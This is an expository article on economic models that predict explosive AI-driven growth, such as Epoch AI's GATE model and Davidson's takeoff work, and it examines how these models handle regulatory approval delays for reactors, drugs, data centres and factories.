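# How models of explosive AI-driven growth, and their critics, treat regulatory delay

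## What is explosive growth, and where could approval rules slow it?

Explosive growth is a rise of 30% or more within one year in gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. GWP normally grows by about 3% a year. Several standard models of economic growth predict explosive growth once artificial intelligence (AI) can do most of the work that people now do. Critics have listed many things that might hold growth back, including the need for approval. In most countries, a public authority must give approval before anyone can carry passengers in a new type of aircraft, start up a nuclear reactor, sell a new medicine or put up an office block, and this can take years. Regulatory delay is the time that approval rules add between a product being technically ready and its lawful use. Some writers on explosive growth leave this delay out, some represent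 it with another quantity in their models, and some think it is decisive.

The 30% threshold was in use by 2021. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, asked whether the world economy could grow ten times faster than its average of about 3% a year since 1900. Growth of 30% a year would double the size of the economy every two or three years, instead of every 20 to 30 years at 3%.

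*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) tightened the definition by requiring annual GWP, after inflation, to exceed 130% of its highest value in any previous year. Comparing with the previous peak excludes recoveries. If a disaster cut GWP from a peak of 100 to 60 and it climbed back to 90 the next year, it would have grown by 50%. That year wouldn't count, because GWP would have to pass 130.

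The world economy is not growing explosively now. The International Monetary Fund expects world growth of 3.1% in 2026, after 3.5% in 2025, as ABC News reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). It expects 2.3% for the United States and 2.1% for the advanced economies together. Ten years of growth at 3.1% would make the world economy a little more than a third larger, while ten years at 30% would make it nearly fourteen times its current size. Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth before 2100, but warn that any such estimate stretches growth models well beyond the conditions in which economists have tested them.

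### The reinvestment loop

The case for explosive growth rests on a difference between machines and people. An economy that produces more this year can invest part of the extra output and have more machines next year, so economists call machines an accumulable input. No amount of investment can bring more adult workers into the world by next year. Machines without people to run them soon add little, so the slow growth of the workforce holds back the rest of the economy. *Explosive Growth from AI*, a review Erdil and Besiroglu wrote at the research institute Epoch AI, describes labour as probably the only key input that the economy cannot readily scale up as it grows.

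AI could change that, because a digital worker (an AI system able to do a person's job) runs on computer chips, which can be accumulated. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the resulting loop in two steps. More capable AI raises output. Higher output pays for more computing power, which developers use to run experiments, train better models and run more copies of existing models, making AI more capable again. The same loop applies to a single AI company if "output" means its revenue.

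The process described so far could make growth fast, but in the models, growth keeps accelerating only if research also improves production. A new idea can be used in a thousand factories as easily as in one. If an economy doubles its workers and machines, and the added researchers also find better methods, output more than doubles. Investment rises in proportion to output, so the next round is larger, and the round after that is larger still.

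Something similar may have happened before. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) treats labour, capital and technology as all able to accumulate over most of the last 10,000 years, because more food allowed more people, and more people had more ideas. Growth sped up over the long run. The cycle stopped when richer families began to have fewer children, and digital workers would restart it. Erdil and Besiroglu add that cheap enough digital workers could push growth past 30% even if research stood still, because their number would rise so quickly.

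Much of the loop could run inside data centres, where one piece of software improves another, but the chips need factories and the data centres need electricity. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that once AI can control dextrous robots, machines could extract materials, make parts, assemble more robots and build factories and power plants without being held back by a shortage of human workers. Approval rules matter most in this physical part of the loop, because a mine or a power plant usually needs a permit and a better training algorithm usually doesn't.

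### Regulating AI, and approving what AI helps to make

People who argue about whether "regulation" will stop explosive growth are often arguing about different rules.

Some writers consider regulation of AI itself. Erdil and Besiroglu list three forms it could take. Governments could restrict very large training runs or make them more expensive. They could bar AI from certain work, for instance in courtrooms or hospitals, unless a human supervises it adequately. Or they could use intellectual property law to keep training data from developers. A more recent model of rapid AI adoption, *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), covers safety tests before release, licences for large training runs, and a phased introduction of AI in finance, health administration and legal services. In that model, compulsory testing is a lag in deployment. All these rules apply to the AI system, its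 developer or its users.

Approval of what AI helps to invent or build is separate from approval of AI itself. Regulators assess whether a reactor, an aircraft or a drug is safe, regardless of who or what designed it. A country with no AI law could therefore still take years to license a reactor that an AI system designed.

The distinction matters because an argument against one kind of rule may not apply to the other. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that governments could hold AI back for decades, partly because better algorithms and cheaper hardware will put advanced AI within reach of more and more developers, who would be hard to police. But cheaper training doesn't shorten the review of a reactor, and reactors are hard to build in secret. Holding AI back would also take new laws and the will to keep them, whereas approval rules for reactors and medicines are already in force and take effort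 to loosen. Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that governments will feel pressure to relax AI laws if the gains are enormous, and this applies at least partly to approval rules too.

One borderline case is a hospital that wants to use AI to read scans, where the AI system is itself the product awaiting approval. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research settings often need another three to five years before widespread use. Immediate approval would remove only part of that delay, because it also includes fitting the system into clinics and training physicians, which are part of diffusion, the spread of a technology after someone has made it into a product.

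Drugs raise a similar difficulty. Human trials are slow partly because effects take time to appear in the body, and a careful company would want to run some trials even if no law required them. Only the extra time that rules add counts as regulatory delay. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives an example that is closer to purely regulatory delay, because biology played no part in the wait. The US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its final trial results, possibly because the agency must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

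### Four ways to put approval into a growth model

In a hypothetical case, an AI system finishes designing a new reactor in a month, and an electricity company wants to build it to supply data centres, which makes the reactor part of the reinvestment loop. The licensing authority takes time to review the design, has other applications to handle, requires humans to make certain judgements, and charges for its work. A growth model cannot include all of these details. An economist who includes approval can represent it as a fixed delay, a limit on approvals per year, a share of tasks that stays unautomated, or an added cost. The later sections identify which of the four each author uses.

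**A fixed delay** postpones approvals without reducing how many are granted each month. If every review takes six years, however many applications come in, and an AI system produces one design a month, the authority will start approving one design a month six years later. A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats the lag between research effort and better technology the same way. If the lag is a few years, the period of rapid progress starts later but still comes. Similarly, when Erdil and Besiroglu spread the effect of investment over several years, their predicted growth rate falls only slightly.

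The footnote concerns the time from research to technology, and the calculation concerns the time it takes to build up a stock of AI workers, so neither result is directly about approval. They apply to the reactor only if licensing works like those lags, and it may not. If the electricity from one reactor runs the computers that design the next, the six-year delay may recur in every cycle.

**A limit on approvals per year.** Now suppose the authority can decide only four applications a year (its approval capacity), while the AI system submits twelve. After five years, the company has submitted 60 designs and received decisions on 20. The newest of the 40 still in the queue will wait ten years. A faster AI system would lengthen the queue without getting more reactors approved.

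In this version, approval capacity is like land because a boom in machines does not produce more of it. But the government could increase it by hiring more reviewers or letting AI do part of the reviewing. How much the limit slows growth also depends on what the authority counts as one application. Four approvals a year might be plenty if companies can build as many copies of an approved design as they like, but that is a severe limit if each site needs its own full review.

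Economists can model approval rules as **a share of tasks that stays unautomated**. They treat the economy as a list of tasks, some of which the law reserves for people. For example, AI could design a reactor, run the safety calculations and order the steel, but a human engineer would have to sign the safety case and a human panel would have to hold the hearing. Erdil and Besiroglu describe bans on AI in courts and hospitals as an "artificial bottleneck" of this kind, and licensing could be modelled the same way.

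How much the reserved tasks hold back output depends on the substitution parameter (ρ), which measures how well plentiful tasks make up for scarce ones. The further ρ is below zero, the less they can. In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's examples, a tenth of all tasks stays with people and ρ is −1, yet output still rises a hundredfold because everyone displaced by automation can move to the remaining tasks. This is a level effect, a one-time rise with no lasting change in the growth rate, but if it were spread over 17 years, growth would still average 30% a year. The example assumes unlimited AI effort on the automated tasks, which Erdil and Besiroglu admit inflates the result.

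The reactor raises another problem, because the calculation treats approval as limited by staff, so that ten times as many reviewers get through ten times as much work. That is true of some parts of licensing, but if the law gives the public 90 days to comment, extra staff can't shorten that period.

**An added cost.** Suppose that the reactor costs $5 billion to build and that licensing adds another $1 billion in fees, paperwork and interest. Each dollar invested then buys a sixth less reactor. If licensing added the same percentage to the cost of every machine and building in the economy, and growth were proportional to what investment buys, a growth rate of 30% would fall to 25%.

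*Unsnarling the Red Tape* (2026) cites an estimate by Coffey and colleagues (2020) that the build-up of federal rules has reduced US growth by about 0.8 percentage points a year since 1980, mainly by distorting investment. That reduction is large compared with growth of 2.3% and would be small compared with 30%, but there is no reason to think it would stay at 0.8 points in an economy that depended on reinvestment, where distorting investment does more harm. The estimate also comes from a model and covers federal regulation in general, not just approval rules.

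An added cost is the easiest of the four for a booming economy to absorb. A company that expects to earn enough from its data centres will pay the extra billion and build them. But paying it will not shorten a six-year review unless some of the money goes into changing how the authority works.

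## What do semi-endogenous models assume about approval?

Many forecasts of explosive growth start from a semi-endogenous growth model, in which research drives growth but new ideas get harder to find, so steady growth needs an ever larger research effort. Erdil and Besiroglu use a version with two equations. The first describes production:

Y = A · K^β

Y is output. K is the stock of accumulable inputs: machines, buildings, computers and, once AI can do people's jobs, digital workers. A is productivity, or the level of technology, and doubling it doubles the output from the same inputs. The exponent β measures how strongly output responds to K. Doubling K doubles output if β is 1, but raises it by only 41% if β is 0.5.

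The second equation describes research:

(1/A) · dA/dt ∝ A^(−φ) · I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of productivity, ∝ means "is proportional to", and I is research spending. If λ is below 1, doubling that spending less than doubles the pace of progress, for instance because teams duplicate each other's work. The term A^(−φ) represents ideas getting harder to find as technology advances, so that the same spending produces less progress.

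In the long run, only the ratio λ/φ matters. Erdil and Besiroglu put it at about 0.32 for the US economy, using estimates by Bloom and co-authors (2020). At that value, productivity roughly doubles each time research spending grows tenfold.

Suppose the economy doubles both K and I. Output eventually rises by a factor of 2^(λ/φ + β). If the exponent is exactly 1, output doubles too and growth stays constant. Growth accelerates if λ/φ + β > 1, because output then more than doubles.

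An economy that depends on human workers does not meet this condition. Elsewhere in their review, Erdil and Besiroglu give labour an exponent of 0.7, which leaves 0.3 for machines and buildings. Adding 0.32 gives 0.62, so doubling the machines and the research budget raises output by only about 54%. AI changes the sum because workers become part of K. A second factory with the same machines and the same digital staff should produce as much as the first, which suggests that β is close to 1. With β at 1, the sum is 1.32, and doubling the inputs multiplies output by two and a half. Even if β is lower, because land or some other input cannot double, growth still accelerates as long as β is above 0.68, since the sum then exceeds 1.

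The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that such forecasts follow trivially from "knife-edge" assumptions. In the simplest model of this family, which has no research equation, growth fades if the exponent on capital is slightly below 1 and rises without limit if it is slightly above. The objection is weaker against the two equations here, since any β between 0.68 and 1 gives acceleration. But the model still has a threshold, and the 0.32 that provides the margin was estimated from an economy in which people did the research.

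### An idea counts from the day of its discovery

Neither equation contains a waiting time. Research raises A in the second equation, and the same A immediately raises output in the first. If an AI system finds a better way to smelt aluminium, output in the model rises at once in every smelter, whereas a real smelter might have to wait for an environmental permit. To represent that wait, an economist would need two measures of technology, one for what researchers know and one for what companies may lawfully use, and a rule for how ideas pass from one to the other. Using a single A sets the approval delay to zero by assumption.

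The same is true of K. Investment adds to the capital stock as soon as it is made, so a reactor waiting for its licence already counts as productive capital. Erdil and Besiroglu do test delays in investment, with the small effect on growth described earlier, but in a separate model in which technology never improves. That test covers a slow build-up of AI workers, but not a delay between an idea and the output it makes possible. Their case for β = 1 also leaves out approval. Copying a factory is physically possible, but the second factory may need its own permit.

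Past data can't easily correct this. On a steady growth path, the long-run return to research equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows for AI research. A constant approval delay makes technology arrive later but doesn't change how fast it grows. So an estimate made this way would be 0.32 whether approval took a month or ten years.

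Leaving out the approval delay does little harm in models of ordinary twentieth-century growth, but it is much less safe at the growth rates that these models predict. If technology improves by 2% a year and approval takes six years, companies use methods about 11% less productive than the best that researchers have developed. If it improves by 20% a year, the same delay leaves companies with methods only about a third as productive as the best.

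### From AI that can do the work to AI that does it

Davidson relies on the same mechanism in his 2021 report, and his summary gives no interval between steps of the reinvestment loop. The summary lists five objections to explosive growth: that 30% growth is far outside anything observed, that some models predict infinite output, that no part of the economy shows explosive growth yet, that automation may have limits, and that research has diminishing returns. Regulation isn't among them, although the summary adds that the report deals with many other objections. It could fall under the fourth, since a law that reserves a task for people limits automation.

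Two years later, Davidson (2023) dealt with the gap between capability and use much more openly in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily do all of them. His simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, uses semi-endogenous equations for progress in software and computer chips. As developers train larger models, AI takes over more tasks, which speeds up research and raises output, and the higher output pays for still larger models. Across 10,000 runs with different assumptions, the median was about three years.

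Davidson lists among the model's limitations that it "assumes no lag between developing and deploying AI". He counts a task as one AI can "readily" perform only if companies would profit from fitting AI into their work and could do so within one year if they made it a priority. The simulation doesn't add that year as a delay. The year also allows for engineering and reorganising work, which a company can do itself, but not for getting permits, which depends on a regulator.

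The missing lag affects the model's growth figures most. Two years before AI can do all cognitive tasks, the median doubling time of GWP is 2.4 years, or about 33% growth a year, which is already explosive. One year before, it is 0.7 years, or roughly 170% a year. Davidson warns in a footnote that the absence of deployment lags strongly suggests these rates are too high. His own forecast makes the transition about 30% longer than the simulation to allow for lags in using AI for AI research, moving workers to new jobs and gathering data. That correction applies to the date when AI could do all cognitive work, not to output growth.

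Davidson treats the lag as minor inside the loop because AI research and chip production don't deal directly with customers. He therefore expects fewer regulations there and less resistance from people who distrust AI. This is plausible for software that helps design a chip or run a chip factory, but it applies less to the factory itself, which still needs a building permit. The simulation does include one physical delay, between research on chips and production of the newest ones. Davidson explains that manufacturers sometimes have to upgrade a plant or build another, but he doesn't mention permits.

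The long version of the same work, *Takeoff speeds report*, separates how fast AI's abilities grow from how fast its effects on the world grow. In one example, AI becomes highly capable very quickly, but regulations, safety concerns and other obstacles keep it out of the economy. If those obstacles disappear gradually over many decades, the economic effects are slow. In another, delays are shorter for more advanced systems, and the effects arrive faster than the abilities did. Davidson regards the effects as probably more important but harder to forecast, and states that his measures of them "don't account for various possible delays". His model's growth figures therefore leave out regulatory delay, though he accepts that it could hold back output for decades.

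### Factories that build factories

The Full Takeoff Model focuses mainly on software and chips. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, covers robots and factories. It describes three stages. First, AI directs human manual workers, which produces a one-time increase in physical output of about tenfold. Then robots run factories that make more robots and more factories. Finally, very small machines copy themselves, with doubling times of days or weeks.

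Permits would affect the second stage most directly, and the note estimates that stage's initial speed in two ways. In 2022, US manufacturing added value equal to about half the value of its physical capital. If all of that value consisted of new factories and machines, the capital stock would double in about two years, and Davidson and Hadshar expect better management by AI to cut this to a year or less. The other estimate compares a robot's earnings with its price. A $100,000 robot that does the work of six people, each earning $40,000 a year, would pay for itself in five months. The note raises this to between one and two years because building new factories would cost more than renting existing ones, and building them in weeks would cost more still. It then lowers the estimate to about a year because AI also makes robots cheaper to build.

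Unlike the two equations, this account includes physical delays. The note argues that the robot loop will be slower than the software loop because a complex factory takes longer to build than an AI system takes to train. It estimates that building a factory takes one to two years today, and treats this as a small obstacle because people have built very ambitious factories in less than a year when they tried hard. Neither estimate includes a separate period for permits. The note mentions regulation in the first stage, as one of several human factors that the spread of AI-directed work will depend on, but gives no number for it.

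Permit delays matter more here than they would in a slower economy, because a one-year wait for a permit is long enough for the robot stock to double. The manufacturing figure also overstates how fast new plants can be built. It mostly describes working plants that got their permits years ago, and the ratio of output to capital doesn't include the time they spent waiting.

Another series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, works through the first estimate in more detail. It uses government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry, to calculate how fast the economy's physical capital could reproduce itself if labour were free. Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, an interview about the series, reports a main result of roughly one doubling a year, "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation". This is the boldest claim about regulation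 in any of these models, because doubling in a year means 100% growth, more than three times the threshold for explosive growth.

An input-output table can easily account for a regulation that makes a power plant more expensive, because the plant then needs more steel, concrete or engineering for the same output. But the table records how much goes into a product, not how long the product has to wait, so a six-year licence review would need a separate assumption about time. The first part of the series also describes its results as maximum growth rates with current production methods. Such a maximum can show that materials and machines wouldn't prevent explosive growth, but not that regulators would permit it.

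### Research that improves AI

The models of 2025 and 2026 focus on a smaller loop, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), progress can feed back by raising capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, or efficiency, the amount of research that a unit of computing power yields on those tasks. Both effects take place within AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the loop in similar terms and warns that a shortage of computing power for experiments, or of data for training, could slow it.

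*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of the AI evaluation organisation METR and eight co-authors, gives the fullest account of how this loop connects to the wider economy. In its basic model, better algorithms make AI more capable, which lets it find still better algorithms. The loop sustains itself if a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the amount of further improvement by more than 1%. The paper then adds the reinvestment loop, in which output pays for data as well as computing power.

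In these equations, capability raises output immediately, just as ideas do in the older growth models. Stocks such as computing power build up slowly only because investment arrives year by year. The equations contain no lag between a capable system and its use, and no term for approval. Regulation appears in the definitions and the discussion. Cunningham and his co-authors call research "automatable" once AI can do it as well as people at the same cost, and add that people might keep doing it because of regulation or slow diffusion. They warn that political and regulatory constraints could substantially slow deployment, and that even minor frictions there would reduce the revenue that pays for more computing power. They also expect that regulatory capacity might lag behind if AI advances very quickly. They don't specify how long any of these delays would last.

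Approval rules affect this model most clearly through data centres. Cunningham and his co-authors report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that projects worth $85 billion have been cancelled over three years. They assume that investment in computing power rises in proportion to output, so 1% more output brings 1% more new computing power. If local authorities approved the same amount of new capacity every year however much money investors offered, more output would not increase new computing power. The feedback through new computing power would then disappear, leaving only the feedback through algorithms and data.

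The paper's empirical analysis tests only the software loop, partly because the economic loops are slower. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many AI benchmarks. By the paper's rough calculation, the loop would sustain itself if each additional point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Recent experience suggests about 9%, which the paper describes as probably too high because it rests on Anthropic engineers' own estimates of how much AI helps them. So the loop probably doesn't sustain itself yet, for reasons unrelated to permits.

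### Why the omission matters less for software

Assuming zero delay is nearly accurate for the software loop. A company that trains a better AI model can usually use it for its own research the same day, without customers or a permit. Models of automated research can therefore leave out approval with little loss of accuracy, as long as they are predicting the quality of AI systems.

The exemption weakens if better algorithms need more computing power to be useful. In the usual formula, capability is C = A · T, where A is now the efficiency of algorithms and T is the computing power used in training, so better algorithms always help. Gundlach and co-authors (2025) found that algorithmic progress has mostly favoured very large training runs. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates an extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) · T. Suppose T is 10. Raising A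 from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until someone builds more data centres. In that case, any delay in permits for those data centres would also delay the software loop. The appendix also offers a milder reading of the evidence. Researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large computers because computers were getting larger, and they might find other kinds if construction stopped.

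Explosive growth also means growth in GWP, and better software raises GWP only when the rest of the economy uses it to produce more. Cunningham and his co-authors think it plausible that AI will rapidly get better at improving algorithms without improving as much at the wider range of work that produces output. Even if AI can do all cognitive work, Davidson guesses that unlimited AI workers with no additional machines or buildings would raise output about sixfold, and that output would then stop rising until there was more physical capital or better technology. Permits affect how quickly the economy could get either.

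A sixfold rise is a large level effect. Spread over nearly seven years, it would amount to growth of 30% a year without any new power plants or factories. Davidson calls the figure a "wild guess", and it depends on hospitals, courts and every other employer being allowed to use AI for all their cognitive work from the start. If he is roughly right, permit requirements for physical projects could not prevent the first few years of explosive growth, but they could determine whether it continued.

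## What does Epoch's GATE model leave out?

Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE) leaves out regulatory approval, as do the models described so far. The omission is unsurprising in those models, which leave out most practical obstacles to growth, but GATE deliberately includes several. *GATE* (2025), by Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, explains that in the model fast construction costs extra, chips wear out, waste heat limits the world's computing power, and tasks that only people can do hold back the rest. Users can change dozens of settings on a public website, and one of them might have the same effect as a delay for approval.

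### From chips to output

GATE has three linked modules. The AI development module turns money into "effective compute", which is raw computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the AI software running on it. The economy can get more of it by buying chips, designing better chips or writing better software. Better software improves every chip already in use, while a better design helps only the chips bought afterwards. Both kinds of research have diminishing returns, as in other semi-endogenous models, and both slow as they approach a technical ceiling.

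The automation module divides effective compute between training AI systems and running them. Training determines which tasks AI can do. Larger training runs automate more tasks only above a threshold, after which every tenfold increase adds the same share of tasks until AI can do them all. Running the systems supplies digital workers, and the number working on a task is proportional to the computing power used for it.

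The macroeconomic module combines people, digital workers and capital. With the default settings, its equation is:

Y = A · T^0.65 · K^0.35

Y is GWP, and K is ordinary capital, meaning buildings and machines other than computing hardware. T is now the combined labour of people and digital workers across all tasks. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another (ρ is −0.65), so the tasks that still need people limit how much the digital workers can add. A is productivity, as in the earlier equations, but in GATE it never changes.

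In GATE, a single imaginary decision-maker, called a social planner, runs the whole economy. Each year the planner divides output between consumption, chips, the two kinds of research and ordinary capital, and divides computing power between training and running AI. The planner aims to maximize a typical household's benefit from consumption over many decades, counting later benefits for less. By default, the planner also knows in advance how much computing power full automation will take. The model has no companies, governments or regulators, so the planner never needs anyone's permission.

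### What the simulations show

With GATE's default settings, the simulated world economy grows by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho (2025), who both helped build the model, call that figure "extremely unlikely" in *AI and explosive growth redux*. Epoch AI warns in its guide to the model's website that the results are not its forecasts and that the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns.

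Potlogea and Ho were surprised by how early growth speeds up. It may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth, when AI has automated between 50% and 70%. Epoch AI's launch post, also titled *GATE* (2025), puts growth at 2 to 20 times the usual 3%, or 6% to 60% a year, over the decade or so that automation takes.

Because the default results looked too high, the team wrote three optional add-ons that slow growth. The first makes the planner undervalue AI research, to reflect that real companies capture only part of its benefits. The second makes the planner unsure how far automation can go. The third keeps workers from changing jobs, so people whose tasks AI takes over can't move to the tasks that remain. With all three switched on, Potlogea and Ho report growth of 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks,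 about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak in the twentieth century. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

### Permission to use AI

All these percentages measure the share of tasks that AI can do, whether or not it does them. Potlogea and Ho mention this only in a note, but it matters a great deal when a task needs regulatory approval. In GATE's equations, the planner can put digital workers on a task as soon as AI becomes capable of it, and only the supply of computing power limits how many. If AI could diagnose illnesses and inspect aircraft but the law still required people to do both, GATE would treat both tasks as automated and include the extra output.

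GATE's result of 20% growth at 30% automation assumes no delay from regulation or from employers' adoption of AI. It also assumes that digital workers can do physical jobs without robots, which Epoch AI admits is unrealistic. Regulatory delay is therefore only one of the obstacles to using capable AI that the model leaves out.

The *GATE* paper comes closest to discussing regulatory delay in its section on limitations. It suggests that later releases may include regulations restricting the automation of certain occupations, such as lawyers and judges. This would keep a share of tasks with people, but it would not cover approval delays, such as the years that a finished reactor design waits for its licence.

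### An economy without new products

A new reactor design could not appear in GATE. The model holds its productivity term, A, constant, so AI raises output only by adding labour. Research improves only chips and AI software, so an economy that has grown tenfold makes more of the same aircraft, reactors and medicines. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss this gap in a podcast episode, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Fradkin complains that in the model everything gets automated and output shoots up, yet nobody uses AI to invent any new technology. His example is a warehouse that could use AI to decide when to run its heating and cooling, an efficiency gain that GATE leaves out.

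In the semi-endogenous models of the previous section, a discovery raises output immediately, so leaving out approval delays exaggerates growth. GATE includes no growth from discoveries outside AI, and the *GATE* paper treats this omission as a reason its results may be too low. The omission also had a practical purpose, since adding such discoveries would often make growth accelerate without limit, which makes the planner's problem very hard to solve. The objection that new inventions take years to approve does not apply to GATE's high growth rates, because they come from far more labour making products that already exist.

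GATE leaves out permit delays for copies of existing products. It adds ordinary capital, such as power stations, factories and office blocks, to the capital stock as soon as the planner has paid for it. If slow permits held the growth of ordinary capital to 3% a year, output in GATE's equation could still grow by 30% a year if combined labour grew by about 47% a year, because extra labour always raises output even when the buildings stay the same. Davidson, by contrast, guessed that unlimited AI workers without more machines or buildings would raise output about sixfold and no further. If he is nearer the truth, GATE is too optimistic about how well an economy could cope with slow building permits. Slow permits would also hold back the growth of labour itself, since digital workers need data centres and chip factories.

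### Could another setting stand in for approval?

The adjustment costs seem the most likely place to find regulatory delay in the model, because one of them is based on construction times. For computing hardware, the *GATE* paper uses a timescale of two years, taken from John VerWey's 2021 study of 635 chip factories, *No Permits, No Fabs*. Depending on the region, the factories took between 1.6 and 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. The study is about regulatory reform, but these times leave out any wait for a permit before construction began.

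GATE's two-year figure sets how steeply the price of computing hardware rises when the planner buys a lot of it quickly. With the default settings, adding chips at a rate of 50% of the existing stock per year costs nearly four times the normal price, and adding them at 100% per year costs ten times the normal price. In both cases the chips are available as soon as the planner pays for them, without a two-year wait.

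Ordinary capital is much cheaper to expand. If the planner adds an amount I to a stock of K, the bill is:

I + a · I² / (2K)

The default value of a is one year, so expanding the stock by 30% in a year adds 15% to the cost. According to the paper's list of settings, about 70% of investment would be wasted if the planner invested an amount equal to the entire stock in one year, but the equation gives a loss of about 27%.

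In the equation, the extra cost of adding a given amount of capital also falls as the economy grows, whereas an authority with a fixed approval capacity gets no faster. GATE starts with about $450 trillion of ordinary capital, and adding another $45 trillion in a year costs 5% extra. Once the stock has doubled, adding the same $45 trillion costs only 2.5% extra.

Adjustment costs slow the planner down because spreading investment over several years is cheaper. When the gains from speed are modest, the result can look much like a delay. But unlike a fixed delay, an adjustment cost is something the planner can always overcome by spending more, and the larger the gains from AI, the more it is worth spending.

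A user could also try the fixed factor, which GATE includes to represent land or natural resources. Investment can't increase it, so it resembles an authority with a fixed approval capacity. By default it has no effect. At its strongest setting, doubling both labour and ordinary capital multiplies output by about 1.6 instead of 2. That would be a mild limit for an approval authority, because the economy could always make up for missing approvals with more workers and machines, whereas a reactor can't legally start without a licence, however many workers are available. Benzell and Fradkin, who make a similar complaint about land and energy, would prefer a fixed factor that holds the economy back more as everything else becomes plentiful. This would be closer to a limit on approvals, though it still wouldn't delay any project.

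Lowering ρ strengthens the Baumol effect. If digital workers became unlimited in a third of all tasks and nobody changed jobs, the combined labour input would rise by 87% at the default ρ of −0.65, but by only 8% at −5, the lowest value allowed. A user could treat a regulator's review of applications as one of the tasks that hold back the rest. But the same ρ applies to every pair of tasks, including those unrelated to regulation. GATE also assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every task, and it has no setting that reserves a task for people by law. A lower ρ can therefore slow growth only until AI can do every task.

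GATE's add-on for investor uncertainty might represent the fear of regulation. In simulations by Potlogea and Ho, the planner believes there is a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks, and so invests less at first. An investor who expected a law against further automation might do the same. But the *GATE* paper requires that full automation turns out to be possible, so the fear is always mistaken, and the planner drops it once AI gets past 30%. The add-on therefore covers the effect of expecting a ban, but not the effect of the ban itself.

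The GATE paper suggests that users could imitate regulation of advanced AI by capping the largest training run or by taxing hardware. A cap limits what AI can do, but it doesn't represent the time a finished design spends waiting for permission. The cap is also a loose limit on AI, because GATE allows extra computing power when the AI is run to make up for a smaller training run. By default, this can automate tasks that would otherwise need a training run about 300 times as large.

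### The $25 trillion puzzle

GATE's planner invests far more in AI than anyone does in reality. In the simulations, the best level of AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, nearly a quarter of world output. Potlogea and Ho compare this with the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners have committed to the Stargate data centre project. Full automation would capture much of the value of the work that people around the world are paid about $50 trillion a year to do, so bringing it forward by even a few years justifies huge spending now.

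Potlogea and Ho say they don't know why real AI investment is so much lower than in GATE. Companies capture only part of the benefits of their research, but the add-on that represents this barely changes the 2025 figure. Adding investor uncertainty as well reduces AI investment from 24% of GWP to about 15%, which is still many times the real level. The remaining explanations they list include expected regulatory barriers to AI adoption. They also mention heavy taxes on unusually high profits, the unknown cost of automating physical work, habit and conformity among investors, and the possibility that GATE is wrong in ways that investors can recognise.

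The puzzle is therefore weak evidence about regulation, because any of these explanations could account for the gap and nothing in the simulations shows which one does. A delay would probably have to be long to explain the gap on its own. If investors discount future income at 5% a year, a six-year wait reduces its value by only about a quarter, whereas the gap is about fiftyfold even if all of Stargate's money counts as a single year's spending. Investors who expected growth of 20% a year would discount that income much more heavily, because people would be far richer by the time it arrived. Investors would also have a stronger reason to hold back if they expected a permanent ban on AI in large parts of the economy rather than a delay.

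Still, if expected barriers are keeping investment down, they are already slowing AI development, so a GATE simulation without them will have AI arriving too early as well as spreading too fast.

### What outside economists asked for

Epoch AI asked the economist Ben Golub to review the paper. Golub recommends publication and praises GATE for taking bottlenecks seriously, unlike many discussions by technology leaders. His only real disagreement is with treating digital workers as labour that an economy can accumulate. He thinks economies accumulate ideas, software and specialised equipment instead. He offers his other points as suggestions for later work, though he calls it a significant limitation that ρ, which sets how well AI and people substitute for each other, is constant. He argues that as AI improves, it may stop assisting experienced workers and start supervising or replacing them,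 so ρ should change during the simulation. He also asks for taxes and subsidies on investment, which he thinks would be easy to add and could change the timing a great deal.

Golub doesn't discuss approval delays, but he does note that AI may create new tasks for people, such as taking part in medical trials of drugs that AI has developed. GATE can't include new tasks because its list of tasks is fixed. Even if it could, it would represent the trials as demand for more volunteers, and adding volunteers would not make any single trial shorter.

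Benzell and Fradkin are much more skeptical of the headline number. Both put the chance of growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand, and reading the paper barely changed their estimates. They disagree about why such growth is unlikely. Fradkin points to housing politics, clinical trials and patients who might refuse an operation by a robot. Benzell replies that clinical trials aren't the main obstacle to such growth within two years. Output would have to rise by that much on average across all sectors, including mining by hand and low-paid cleaning, and the machines to do such work don't exist yet. He estimates that perhaps 25% of work could be automated without new equipment, and AI would have to take over all of that 25% to produce such growth.

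Benzell's argument is persuasive for 2027, because permits can't hold back robots that nobody has built. It applies less to the 2030s, when the robots might be ready and their factories might need permits.

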